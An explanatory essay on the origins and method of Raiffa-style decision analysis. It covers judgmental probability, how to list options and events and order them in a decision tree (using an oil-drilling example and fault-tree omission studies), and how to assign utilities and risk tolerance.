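# Raiffa's decision analysis: a step-by-step procedure for choosing under uncertainty

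## Where decision analysis came from and the ideas it rests on

Decision analysis is a procedure for choosing between actions whose results depend on things the person choosing can neither control nor foresee. For example, an oil company with the right to drill on a plot of land can drill now, sell the right, or first pay for a seismic test, which sends shock waves into the ground and records the echoes. Nobody knows whether there is oil below. The test would give some evidence but not a certain answer, and a dry hole costs a great deal of money. A surgeon weighing a risky operation faces the same kind of problem, and so does a manufacturer who must choose the size of a factory before knowing how well the product will sell.

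The company's options are the courses of action open to it. Whether there is oil is an event, and the result of a particular sequence of choices and events is a consequence. In a decision analysis, the company lists its options and the events that matter, puts them in time order, sets a value on each consequence and judges how likely each event is. It then calculates which plan fits those judgments. Howard Raiffa, a mathematician, and Robert Schlaifer, a classicist who had taken up statistics, worked out the procedure at Harvard Business School around 1960. The engineer Ronald Howard developed a version at Stanford a few years later.

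In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) set out to identify a course of action "logically consistent with the decision maker's own preferences" and with the weights that person gives to the possible states of the world. They thought it hopeless to look for the best of all possible courses of action. In their approach, the decision maker picks a few reasonable contenders by intuition and uses formal analysis only where it seems likely to be worth the effort.

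One objection is that a company with foolish beliefs about geology will get a plan based on them. Raiffa and Schlaifer replied that a responsible manager's judgments usually rest on a good deal of objective evidence, so a choice that agrees with the judgments also agrees with the evidence. This is a claim about managers that the calculations cannot prove.

### Expected value and judgmental probability

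The arithmetic starts from expected value, the average of the possible amounts, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a shopkeeper can buy a seasonal item for $6 and sell it for $10, leftovers are worthless, and customers will want either 10 or 20 of them. An order of 10 brings a profit of $40 either way. An order of 20 brings $80 if demand is high and loses $20 if it is low. If the two levels of demand are equally likely, the larger order has an expected value of 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (−20) = $30, so the smaller order is better. If the probability of high demand is 0.7, the larger order's expected value rises to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−20) = $50, and it becomes the better choice. The two orders have the same expected value when that probability is 0.6.

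The larger order will not earn exactly $30 or $50 in any season; these averages are used only to rank the options. They also ignore the shopkeeper's attitude to risk. Someone who could not survive a loss might sensibly take the certain $40 even at a probability of 0.7. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli addressed this problem by averaging the money's utility, a measure of what it is worth to the person, instead of the money itself (Edwards, Miles and von Winterfeldt, 2007, *Advances in Decision Analysis*).

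The choice in the example depends on whether the probability is 0.5 or 0.7, so it matters what such a number means. A judgmental probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes that an event will happen. A geologist who gives 0.3 for oil on this plot thinks it as likely as drawing a red ball from a bag of three red balls and seven white ones. Another geologist may give 0.5 without either of them having made a mistake. A probability can also be defined as a long-run frequency, so that the chance of a six is one in six because a fair die thrown many times shows a six about a sixth of the time. This definition is of little use to the oil company, because the first drilling of a plot can't be repeated.

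People still have to revise judgmental probabilities in light of evidence. A person's probability of finding oil before seeing a seismic test is the prior probability, and the revised probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' theorem, a rule from the eighteenth century, gives the posterior from the prior and from how probable the test result would be with oil and without it. People who reason this way are therefore called "Bayesian". Raiffa and Schlaifer thought the label misleading, because many decisions require judgmental probabilities but not the theorem. The idea of probability as belief was also much older than their work. Miles (2007), in *The Emergence of Decision Analysis*, argues that the field could not develop until this idea had taken the form that Frank Ramsey gave it in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s, and until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had supplied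 a matching measure of preference in the 1940s.

People study decisions for different purposes, and a good many quarrels about decision analysis come from mixing them up. Edwards and colleagues follow a distinction that Raiffa helped to draw in 1988:

- Descriptive theory concerns how people actually choose. Example: "Drillers who have just struck oil overrate their next plot."
- Normative theory concerns what consistent choice requires. Example: "Whoever prefers drilling to selling, and selling to waiting, should prefer drilling to waiting."
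- Prescriptive theory concerns how to help real people, with their limits, to choose better. Example: "Ask the geologist for the probability of oil in two different ways, and talk over any mismatch."

The normative example could still hold even if the descriptive one were false, and people who break the normative rule do not refute it. Edwards and colleagues call decision analysis "unabashedly normative in theory and thoroughly prescriptive in practice". Raiffa reached that combination slowly, after several theories failed to help with the decisions he faced.

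### From submarines to a change of faith

Raiffa began in operations research, the scientific study of military and later industrial operations, which developed during the Second World War. As a student at the University of Michigan in the late 1940s, he worked on submarine detection for the US Office of Naval Research. In *Decision Analysis*, a memoir that shares its main title with his 1968 book, Raiffa (2002) remembers the early field as a way of giving advice. An armed service would bring an ill-formed problem, and the analysts, mostly engineers and physicists, would structure it enough to think about it systematically, often using only high-school algebra. They didn't worry much if a probability was somebody's judgment. As the subject matured, researchers gained better tools but largely left messy decisions for tidier problems that rewarded advanced mathematics, such as the behaviour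 of queues. They also came to accept probabilities only as long-run frequencies.

Raiffa used judgmental probabilities before he knew that they were controversial. In a 1950 report for the Navy project, he studied the game now called the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. To work out how to play it, say, 20 times in a row, he wrote down his own probabilities for how other people would play and looked for the best reply. He told the statistician Fienberg (2008), in *The Early Statistical Years*, that this had seemed the natural thing to do.

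The leading theory of decisions in statistics at that time came from Abraham Wald at Columbia University. He treated a statistical problem as a choice among decision rules, each a complete list of what to do for every possible sample result. He compared rules by how well each would do in every possible state of the world. For example, if one rule for accepting or rejecting crates of machine parts does at least as well as another however many parts are defective, and better in some cases, the other can be discarded. Usually, though, one rule does better with good crates and the other with bad crates. Neither can then be discarded, and it is hard to choose between them without some view on how common bad crates are.

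Wald declined to take that step. His book is full of Bayesian rules, which start from a prior probability for each state, but Raiffa told Fienberg that the priors were a mathematical device for finding the rules that survive. They never represented anyone's opinion, and Wald never used them to pick a rule.

Wald died in an air crash over India, and Columbia needed someone who knew his book. Raiffa got the job. He also had to teach the standard methods of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, such as hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, and he gradually stopped believing in them as a guide to decisions. A 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff finally convinced him. It used the sure-thing principle, which Chernoff credited to Herman Rubin. Roughly, if two options have the same consequence when some event happens, that event should not affect the choice between them. Raiffa concluded that results an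 experiment could have produced, but did not, should not affect what to do next.

The standard methods break this rule. Raiffa's example is a run of nine failures followed by a success. Suppose the hypothesis under test is that success and failure are equally likely. If the experimenter had planned exactly ten trials, the test uses the probability of getting at most one success in ten, which is 11/1024, or about 0.011. If the experimenter had planned to continue until the first success, the test uses the probability that this takes at least ten trials, which is 1/512, or about 0.002. The same results therefore count as much stronger evidence against the hypothesis under the second plan. A Bayesian takes from the experiment only the probability of the results that occurred. With a success rate of *p*, that is (1 − *p*)⁹*p* under either plan, so the conclusion is the same.

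Raiffa compared becoming a Bayesian to a religious conversion. His colleagues held that statistics was a science with no place for opinions, and they opposed judgmental probabilities so firmly that he became what he called a "closet Bayesian". Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* derived both probabilities and utilities from rules of consistent choice, answered such critics that it was better to build on shifting sands than on a void. Raiffa read the book only after his own conversion, and it reassured him that he was on the right track.

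The disagreement at Columbia was partly about which problems were worth solving. Most of Raiffa's colleagues wanted to infer facts about a population from a sample. Raiffa's standard problem was how much a shopkeeper should stock when demand is unknown. The shopkeeper would use a survey to revise the probability of high demand, say from 0.5 to 0.7, and the survey is worth its cost only if such a revision could change the order. Without a probability for demand, there is no obvious way to work out what the survey is worth to the shopkeeper.

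### Business cases, Schlaifer and the oil drillers

In 1957 Harvard offered Raiffa a post shared between its new statistics department and its business school. He and his wife Estelle scored and weighted ten objectives to compare Harvard with Columbia. The choice had felt close, but Harvard came out clearly ahead. They told friends and family that they were going, kept the news from the university, and waited a week to see how they slept.

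Raiffa had expected to spend most of his time among the statisticians, but the business school changed his mind. Its students prepared two or three cases a day, most of them real decisions with conflicting objectives and a great deal of uncertainty, and he felt he had the wrong tools for them. He also met Schlaifer, who had trained as a historian of ancient Greece and had one semester of calculus. When the school's only statistician retired, Schlaifer had to take over the course. He read the standard authorities and decided that they did not address a businessman's main problem of how to act under uncertainty. He then built his own theory on managers' judgmental probabilities, without knowing that anyone else had done so. Raiffa tutored him in mathematics. He would teach Schlaifer some linear algebra in the morning, and in the afternoon Schlaifer would show him how to apply it. According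 to Edwards and colleagues, the new ideas first appeared in book form in Schlaifer's *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* (1959).

Even statisticians who accepted the philosophy doubted that it would work in practice. They thought the calculations were too hard, and they expected real experts to refuse to state probabilities. The 1961 book addressed the first concern with a compendium of methods and formulas, many of which reduce the step from prior to posterior to simple algebra. To address the second, Raiffa, Schlaifer and their students asked design engineers and marketing specialists, many from DuPont and Ford, for probabilities, and they gave them willingly. Determining how good those probabilities were was harder and occupied the group for years.

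Decision trees, the field's best-known tool, came out of teaching. Raiffa had drawn trees to represent games in *Games and Decisions* (1957), which he wrote with the psychologist Duncan Luce. For business students with little mathematics, he adapted them into diagrams that set out choices and events in time order. The standard statistical problem became a tree with four moves, in which the person chooses an experiment, chance determines its result, the person chooses a final act, and chance reveals the true state of the world. Statisticians of the older school had little use for the diagram because they would not assign probabilities to either chance move. A Bayesian can assign both and then use the tree to reach a recommendation.

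But the statistical format's four moves were too few for many of the school's cases, as Raiffa learned from a thesis on oil drilling. Jack Grayson, a doctoral student in finance, wanted to describe how wildcatters, who drill exploratory wells in unproven ground, make their decisions. Raiffa pushed him to ask how they should make them. (The interview with Fienberg dates this to 1961–62, while the memoir dates Grayson's published study to 1960 in one place and 1962 in another.) The format separates gathering information from the action that follows, but drilling an exploratory well does both at once. The format also had no room for the syndicates that drillers form to share risks. Other business cases involved several uncertainties at a time, some of which could not be sampled and could be judged only by a production manager or a marketing specialist. Raiffa decided that forcing these cases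 into an inference about one unknown quantity was more trouble than it was worth.

Schlaifer agreed and went further. Raiffa, Schlaifer and John Pratt had nearly finished a textbook version of the 1961 theory, about a thousand pages long, which circulated in a blue binder. Raiffa and Schlaifer lost interest in it, and it did not come out as a finished book until 1995. They began calling themselves managerial economists, and Schlaifer built a course on decisions under uncertainty for all 800 first-year students, some of whom burned one of his books at the end of one semester.

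That new title did not suit Raiffa for long, because he had become interested in problems in public health, clinical medicine and government policy, where expected profit was seldom the right thing to maximise. In 1964 he began teaching a graduate course called "decision analysis" in Harvard's economics department. His lectures became the book *Decision Analysis* (1968), which he later criticised for passing too quickly over the work that comes before the mathematics.

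### Who named it

Ronald Howard's training also came out of wartime operations research. His teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Philip Morse and George Kimball, had written the first important book on the subject. He adopted the view of Laplace and the physicist Edwin Jaynes that a probability expresses a person's state of knowledge. *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute by four of his associates in the magazine of INFORMS, the American operations research society, reports that he was giving a seminar at General Electric when someone asked whether what he was teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course" and spent that night wondering how. In the journalist Justin Fox's *Πως θα ξέρεις ότι πήρες τη σωστή απόφαση*, a Greek version of an article on Howard, the engineers instead needed help with fitting a superheater into a new reactor.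 In both versions, a practical decision exposed a gap between the theory and its use. Howard responded by joining statistical decision theory to systems analysis, the modelling of large engineering projects, so that an analyst could represent the reactor as well as the beliefs about it.

Most accounts credit Howard with the name, and they disagree about the year:

| Source | What it reports |
|---|---|
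| Foreword by Howard and James Matheson, his long-time collaborator | someone coined the term in 1963 |
| Stanford's engineering school | Howard named the field in 1964 |
| Society's biography of Howard | he announced the discipline at a Boston conference in 1965 |
| Abstract of a 2009 interview | his first publication with the term came in 1966 |

The 1963 date comes from Howard and Matheson (1984), in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, who cite only Howard's own paper, published in 1966, to support it. Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’* is also a later source, a tribute from Howard's own university, and it calls Raiffa a co-developer of the discipline. INFORMS's *Brief Biography* adds that Howard preferred "decision analysis" to "decision engineering" because it made it easier for people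 to see that the analyst was there to help them decide. The firmest date is 1966, which Garber (2009) gives in *An Interview with Ronald A. Howard*. Raiffa's memoir supports it by listing Howard's paper of that year as the first in print to refer to decision analysis.

Howard published the name first. It is less clear who used it first, because Raiffa dates his own course to 1964 and these accounts cite no earlier document. Raiffa wrote that Howard had adopted the name independently. In Raiffa's case, people called him "Mr. Decision Tree" and his work "decision-tree analysis", and after a few years they dropped the "tree". The two men developed their ideas less independently than they adopted the name. According to the 2026 INFORMS tribute, Howard had "numerous interactions" with Raiffa before leaving Massachusetts for Stanford in 1965.

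Howard and Matheson criticized people who still treated the decision tree as the whole of the subject, comparing this to mistaking the scalpel for surgery. They wrote that most of the effort in a real analysis goes into finding and formulating the right problem and interpreting the results, and little into the computation.

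## Listing the options and events and putting them in order

Raiffa's 1968 book gives the person deciding five things to do before any calculation:

1. List the options, both for gathering information and for acting.
2. List the events that may occur.
3. Put the options and events in order of time.
4. Decide how good or bad each consequence would be.
5. Judge how likely each event is.

Steps 1 to 3 produce a diagram, and steps 4 and 5 add numbers to it. Mistakes in the diagram are hard to repair later, because the arithmetic only compares what the person has put into it.

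Raiffa and Schlaifer had asked for nearly the same things in 1961, as six formal inputs. One of their examples concerns a lot of 1,000 items, some of which may be defective. Someone must accept or reject the whole lot and may first inspect a sample. The six inputs match the later steps as follows:

| Step in 1968 | Input in 1961 | For the 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| List the options | Experiments | Inspect none, one, two and so on up to all 1,000 |
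| | Terminal acts | Accept or reject the lot |
| List the events | Outcomes of experiments | How many defective items turn up in the sample |
| | States of the world | How many of the 1,000 are defective |
| Put them in order | None | |
| Value the consequences | Utilities | A number for each combination of sample size, sample result, act and state |
| Judge the probabilities | Probabilities | For each sample size, how likely each pairing of result and state is |

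In the 1961 theory, the four moves always came in the same order, so the analyst did not have to specify it. By 1968, working out the order had become a separate step.

Barclay, Brown and Kelly (1977) divide the work differently in *Handbook for Decision Analysis*, a manual for American defence officials. They describe every decision using four elements: the acts available at the start, the possible consequences of each, how attractive those consequences are, and how likely they are. Their scheme is shorter than Raiffa's, but unlike his first step, it doesn't prompt a beginner to look for ways of gathering information.

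### The options

An oil prospector has the right to drill on one plot of land and must decide whether to do so. The prospector can first pay a crew to do a seismic test. A quick list of options might be "test, drill, walk away".

That list is flawed because the prospector can test and then drill. Someone who treats "test" and "drill" as alternatives may conclude that drilling is better and never consider testing first and drilling only if the result is good. At any one point, choosing one option must mean giving up the others. The prospector therefore chooses first whether to test, and then whether to drill.

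If a person can combine options, the combinations go on the list. A prospector with rights to two plots and enough money to drill both has four options: drill neither, drill only the first, drill only the second, or drill both. Listing just "first plot" and "second plot" would leave out drilling neither and drilling both.

"Don't drill" is ambiguous too. It can mean letting the right lapse, keeping it for later or selling it, and these may leave the prospector in quite different positions. If a buyer would pay more after an encouraging test, selling should have its own branch. To keep the problem small, we can assume that nobody wants to buy the right and that it soon expires, so not drilling means letting it lapse.

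The list of options includes both gathering information and choosing not to. Raiffa and Schlaifer show why with an example about a component for a complicated electronic system. The maker can adjust the component by hand, at extra expense, or install it as it is. The only available test is expensive and sometimes wrong, so their list of experiments has two entries, "experiment" and "do not experiment".

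With their numbers, the best plan that includes the test has an expected utility of 76, and the best plan without it has 82, so the maker should adjust the component straight away. This is true even though the test is informative enough to settle what to do. The maker would do better to leave the component alone after a favourable result and to adjust it after an unfavourable one. An analyst who took the test for granted and started the diagram at its result would have missed the better plan. The opposite mistake is to list only "adjust" and "don't adjust" without asking whether a test exists.

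This procedure can handle the exploratory wells that did not fit the 1961 format, because the person lists each well as an option and then asks what might happen next.

The procedure doesn't explain where good options come from. Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who studied how organisations make decisions, argued in the 1950s that people search until they find an option that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. He called this "satisficing". If he was right, a method for finding the best option is based on a false account of how people choose, and requires a complete list of options that nobody has.

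In their reply, Raiffa and Schlaifer agreed with most of this, since their own approach leaves the first selection of contenders to intuition. They thought "satisficing" was "as good a word as any" for that selection and for any informal weeding-out that followed. They also conceded that in many situations informal thinking will rightly leave just one contender, making formal analysis unnecessary.

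The reply is a good answer to the charge that the method demands the impossible, since a prospector can compare drilling now with testing first without surveying every use of the land. But it also means the method can't make up for a poor list. If the prospector never thinks of bringing in a partner to share the cost, no later step will add that option. One could treat "spend another week looking for options" as an option with a cost, like the seismic test. The prospector would then have to judge how likely the search is to find a worthwhile option, and it's hard to see what they could base that judgment on.

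Barclay and colleagues offer a more modest defence, arguing that when people draw a decision as a diagram, they can see where they disagree and whether the disagreement matters. A colleague who reads the prospector's list may notice that it leaves out the option of taking a partner. Psychologists have used lists of events to test how often readers notice such gaps.

### The events

Two sets of events matter to the prospector. The first is what lies in the ground, which may be dry (no oil worth pumping), wet (a moderate amount) or soaking (a great deal). The second is the result of the seismic test, which shows the shape of the rock layers. Oil tends to collect where the layers form a trap. The crew will report no structure (discouraging), an open structure (somewhat better) or a closed structure (the most hopeful).

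The list of test results has to stay separate from the list of what the plot may contain. A closed structure is evidence of oil, but a plot that has one can still turn out to be dry. Reading "closed structure" as "oil" treats an uncertain test as a perfect one.

Within each list, the events must exclude one another and cover every case. If "wet" meant "any oil at all", a soaking plot would count as both wet and soaking, so the probabilities would add up to more than 1 and the analysis would count the chance of a soaking plot twice. If the prospector left out "soaking", its probability would have to be divided between "dry" and "wet", and drilling would look worse than it is. Defining events precisely, for example by stating how many barrels "wet" stands for, helps prevent both problems and lets two people agree afterwards on which event occurred.

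Listing every case is harder than it looks. For example, the seismic crew might return with an unreadable record, which the list of three results leaves out. A prospector who thinks this is a real possibility should add it as a fourth result. The usual safeguard is a branch for "anything else", which makes any list logically complete but helps much less with judging how likely that branch is.

In *Fault Trees* (2012, a reprint of a 1978 paper), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people notice what a list leaves out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. Filling in its branches is the same task as judging a list of events in a decision analysis, though a fault tree contains no choices. Their tree showed why a car might fail to start, with six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine trouble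 and mischief) and a seventh branch for all other problems.

Participants had to say, out of every 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, how many each branch accounted for. Some saw the full tree. Others saw a tree from which the experimenters had removed three of the named causes. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. People who allowed for the missing causes would have moved the whole of their share to "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

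| Who judged | Causes removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the omitted causes' share went to the causes still listed. When the starting system, ignition and mischief were left out, the share the students gave the battery rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, and the share they gave the fuel system rose from 19.3% to 30.9%. A second study found the same pattern, and people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

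The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. On the same shortened tree, they moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "other", while the students moved about one-sixth, so Slovic and colleagues are a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive as ordinary people. The exact sizes are not very reliable, because only 13 mechanics judged the full tree and a different 16 judged the shortened one. Even so, the mechanics missed more than half of what was gone, in a subject they dealt with every day.

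One explanation is that people judge an event to be likely when examples come easily to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. A cause missing from the tree is harder to think of. People might also trust the tree to contain everything important. Or they might be unsure where a cause belongs, and put a faulty ignition switch under "battery" when they can't see an ignition branch. Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations by varying how believable the story behind the tree was and by watching how people thought up causes and sorted them into branches. The study found that biased availability was a broad threat to such estimates. Unclear categories could make the estimates worse, which is another reason to insist on events that exclude one another.

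How a person divides a list can also affect their probability judgments, even when the list is complete. Participants in the 1978 experiments judged that a set of problems accounted for about 30% more failures when it appeared as two branches than when it appeared as one. If this carries over to oil, a prospector who splits "soaking" into "soaking" and "gusher" may give the pair a higher total probability than "soaking" alone, even though both lists obey the rules and describe the same plot. A sensible precaution is to judge the probabilities with the list divided in two different ways and look into any mismatch.

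Another finding was that adding detail to a tree made little difference. People who saw only a branch's name could estimate fairly well how troublesome it would seem when described in detail. So the prospector gains more from adding a short branch for "unreadable record" than from adding detail to the three results already there.

Professional engineers have made similar omissions. The nuclear plant at Browns Ferry in Alabama had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. Their control cables ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five systems. An analysis that lists five separate failures, with no branch for a common cause, will make the loss of all cooling look almost impossible. Slovic and colleagues also mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital control systems.

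These experiments concerned events and did not require anyone to think of options. The same weakness probably applies to options, since an unlisted option is as easy to overlook as an unlisted cause. A prospector drawing a diagram alone is arguably worse off than the students, because the diagram will include only the branches the prospector thought of.

### The order

The third step is to put the choices and events in order of time, placing each event at the point when the person learns of it. Any oil under the plot has been there for millions of years, but the prospector finds out about it only by drilling, so in the diagram it comes after the choice to drill. The test result comes earlier, between the choice to test and the choice to drill.

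The number of defective items in the lot of 1,000 is fixed before anybody inspects a sample. Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 description of the format is therefore a little misleading, because it treats the decision as a game in which a fictitious player called "chance" chooses the state of the world on the last move. In his memoir Raiffa calls this move the "revelation" of the true value, which is closer to what happens.

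Putting an event too early gives the person knowledge that they won't have. A small example that de Neufville uses in *Decision Analysis Basics*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes it possible to see how much damage this does. Someone must decide whether to take a raincoat when the probability of rain is 0.4. Taking it is worth 5 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't. Leaving it at home is worth −10 if it rains and 4 if it doesn't. The expected values are:

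- Take the raincoat: 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−2) = 0.8
- Leave it at home: 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × 4 = −1.6

Taking the raincoat is better, and the decision is worth 0.8. Suppose someone draws the rain before the choice, perhaps because the clouds have already formed. In that diagram the person takes the raincoat whenever it rains and leaves it whenever it doesn't, so the decision seems to be worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 4.4. The extra 3.6 comes from wrongly assuming that the person knows whether it will rain when they choose. In the oil problem, the same mistake would make it look as if the prospector could always avoid drilling a dry hole.

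In the fuller version of the example, the person can check the weather forecast before choosing. The forecast goes before the choice of raincoat because the person hears it first, and the weather still comes after the choice. The person can also choose not to check the forecast, which leads back to the simple problem with its value of 0.8.

With the order settled, the prospector can draw a decision tree, which starts at the left and spreads out to the right. Barclay and colleagues compare it to a road map that shows the possible destinations, what may happen on the way and where the traveller will have to choose again. By the usual convention, a square marks a decision node, where the person chooses, and a circle marks a chance node, where the person learns which event has occurred.

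The prospector's tree begins with a square and two branches, for testing and not testing. The branch for testing leads to a circle with three branches, one for each result. Every result leads to a square, where the prospector chooses whether to drill. The branch for not testing leads directly to a square with the same choice. Wherever the prospector drills, a circle follows, with branches for dry, wet and soaking. Wherever the prospector doesn't drill, the path simply ends. Written out, the tree looks like this:

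- Pay for the test
  - No structure
    - Drill: dry, wet or soaking (3 end points)
    - Don't drill (1 end point)
  - Open structure
    - Drill: dry, wet or soaking (3 end points)
    - Don't drill (1 end point)
  - Closed structure
    - Drill: dry, wet or soaking (3 end points)
    - Don't drill (1 end point)
- Don't test
  - Drill: dry, wet or soaking (3 end points)
  - Don't drill (1 end point)

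The tree has 16 end points, 12 with the test and 4 without it. Each one represents a complete sequence of choices and events, and its consequence depends on the whole sequence. Four of the end points involve a dry hole. Three of these come after a test, so they leave the prospector worse off than the fourth by the cost of the test.

"Don't drill" has one end point at each place where it appears because the prospector who doesn't drill never finds out what was in the ground, and what was there wouldn't change the consequence. The strict format of 1961 puts a last move by chance after every act, which would give three end points at each of those places and 24 in the whole tree. Barclay and colleagues likewise say that every path must end with an event. Following this rule does no harm, since the three consequences are identical and averaging them changes nothing, but leaving out the extra event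 makes the tree smaller.

The choice about drilling appears four times in the tree, once for each thing the prospector may know when making it. This lets the prospector plan to drill after a closed structure and walk away after no structure. De Neufville stresses the difference between such a plan and a fixed schedule. In his example, a manager with a fixed schedule does A in the first period and B in the second. A manager with a plan that responds to events does A first, then B if there is growth, C if there is stagnation and D if there is a loss. If the prospector drew the choice to drill only once, before the test result, the plan could not use that result.

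Decision trees grow quickly. If the price of oil may be low, medium or high, and the prospector will learn it only after striking oil, each "wet" and each "soaking" splits into three, and the tree has 32 end points instead of 16. A second kind of test, with three results of its own, would add 12 end points to the original tree. The problem of the lot of 1,000 items has about 335 million possible paths, counting every sample size, sample result, act and state, even though it looks simple. De Neufville asks his students when a tree becomes a "messy bush". Raiffa and Schlaifer pointed out that people can draw a complete tree only when the lists are very short, though they thought a partial drawing could still help a good deal.

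Anyone who draws a tree has to decide what to leave out. One test is whether an event could affect either what the person does or how well things turn out. If the prospector has already agreed to sell any oil at a set price, the market price can't affect either, so it needs no branch. Barclay and colleagues hold that a diagram could in theory include everything relevant to a decision, but that analysts usually build a partial model, such as one that covers only the money. The person then has to weigh the other considerations separately, and may reasonably choose an option other than the one that comes out best in the diagram.

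The person also has to decide where each path should stop. A prospector who strikes oil will face new choices, such as how many more wells to drill and when to sell up, and each of these could extend the tree by years. The prospector can stop a path at any point where they can put a sensible value on the position reached. In the tree above, every path stops at "dry", "wet", "soaking" or "don't drill", so the single amount the prospector writes beside "wet" has to include all later income and costs from a moderately productive well.

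## Putting values on the consequences

Each of the 16 end points in the prospector's tree needs a value, and in this problem the values start out as amounts of money. In thousands of dollars, net of drilling costs, a dry plot brings −70, a wet one 50 and a soaking one 200, while not drilling brings 0. The seismic test costs 10, which is subtracted from every end point that follows it, so a dry hole after a test brings −80. The 16 end points have eight different amounts.

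### Why averages of money can mislead

A company that drills a hundred such plots a year can reasonably judge each one by its expected value, because the soaking wells will help pay for the dry holes. A firm with $140,000 in the bank can't rely on the average in this way, because two dry holes in a row would use up its money and it couldn't keep drilling to recover the loss.

People are cautious even with sums that could not ruin them. *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) describes seminars in which senior executives of large companies bid for the right to toss a coin for $200. The toss has an expected value of $100, but most bid between $40 and $60.

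If $60 is the most someone would bid for a gamble, that bid is close to what decision analysts call their certainty equivalent, the sure amount they find exactly as good as the gamble. For a gamble they already own, it is the lowest price at which they would sell. A certainty equivalent can be negative, as in an example from Barclay and colleagues of a gamble with an even chance of gaining $80 or losing $70. Its expected value is $5, but a cautious person might pay up to $7 to get out of it, which makes the certainty equivalent −$7.

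It is easier for the prospector to settle an attitude to risk once, by giving every consequence a utility, than to state a certainty equivalent at every chance node. Both methods solve the tree, but in a large tree the second takes many judgments, which are hard to keep consistent.

### Finding utilities by asking

The questions work like this:

1. Pick the best and the worst consequence. Here they are 200 (a soaking plot without a test) and −80 (a dry hole after a test). Give them utilities of 1 and 0.
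2. Pick any other consequence, such as 0 for walking away. Compare having it for sure with a gamble that gives the best consequence with probability *p* and otherwise the worst.
3. Change *p* until the two seem equally good. That value of *p* is the utility of the consequence.
4. Do the same for the remaining consequences.

The prospector will probably take the gamble if *p* is 0.95 and will surely walk away if it is 0.1, so we can narrow the range from both ends to find the value at which they are indifferent. Suppose that value is 0.6. The gamble then has an expected value of 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × (−80) = 88, yet the prospector finds it no better than nothing. Someone who considered only expected money would be indifferent at about 0.29, where the expected value is zero.

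A prospector who is willing to swap each consequence for the gamble they consider equally good can compare options by their average utility, because that average is then the overall chance of getting the best consequence. Whether people ought to accept such swaps is a separate question.

The values 0 and 1 for the ends of the scale are arbitrary, like the numbers on a thermometer for the freezing and boiling points of water. Barclay and colleagues use 0 and 100. They also reverse the question, fixing the gamble and asking what sure amount would be equally good. In their example, a gamble either wins $50,000 or loses $20,000, and the decision maker finds it exactly as good as $0 when the chance of winning is 66%. When that chance is 90%, the sure amount rises to about $30,000. A curve drawn through a few such points gives the utilities of the amounts in between. Many people find even odds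 easier to think about, so an analyst may keep the odds even and vary the amounts.

### Risk tolerance

For amounts of money, one formula often fits the curve well enough:

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/R)

Here x is the amount and R is the person's risk tolerance, in the same units. The smaller R is, the more sharply the curve bends and the more cautious the person. As R grows very large, the curve approaches a straight line and the person chooses by expected value. The formula gives 0 a utility of 0 and bad losses a large negative number, but it is easy to rescale the results so that they run from 0 to 1. For the oil problem with R at 100, that is $100,000, they are:

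| Consequence | Amount | Utility if only averages of money matter | Utility if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soaking, no test | 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soaking, after a test | 190 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Wet, no test | 50 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wet, after a test | 40 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Don't drill, no test | 0 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Don't drill, after a test | −10 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Dry, no test | −70 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
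| Dry, after a test | −80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the last column, more than half of the scale covers the range from a loss of 80 to breaking even, and the rest covers the much wider range from 0 to 200.

An analyst can estimate R roughly by asking for the largest amount at which the person would accept even odds of winning that amount or losing half of it. Someone whose limit is winning $100,000 or losing $50,000 has a risk tolerance of about $100,000. More precisely, if the formula holds, the answer is 0.96 times R. McNamee and Celona's version offers three chances in four of winning an amount and one in four of losing the same amount, which gives 1.10 times R. A perfectly consistent person's answers to the two tests will therefore differ by about 14%. This seldom matters, because the analyst can try a range of values for R and see whether the best option changes, as it may in the oil problem.

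Once R is known, the certainty equivalent of a gamble is roughly its expected value minus its variance divided by 2R, where the variance is the average squared distance of the possible amounts from their expected value. For even odds of winning 20 or losing 10, with R at 100, this gives 5 − 225/200, or about 3.9, which matches the exact answer to one decimal place. The approximation is accurate only when the amounts are small compared with R. For even odds of winning 200 or losing 80, it gives −38, while the exact answer is about −17.

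McNamee and Celona trust the formula as long as none of the amounts is much larger than R. When more is at stake, they think people should look at the full range of possible results for themselves. The prospector's 200 is twice R, so it's worth checking the formula against the prospector's answers to a direct question or two. The formula gives 0.59 for walking away, which is very close to the 0.6 the prospector stated.

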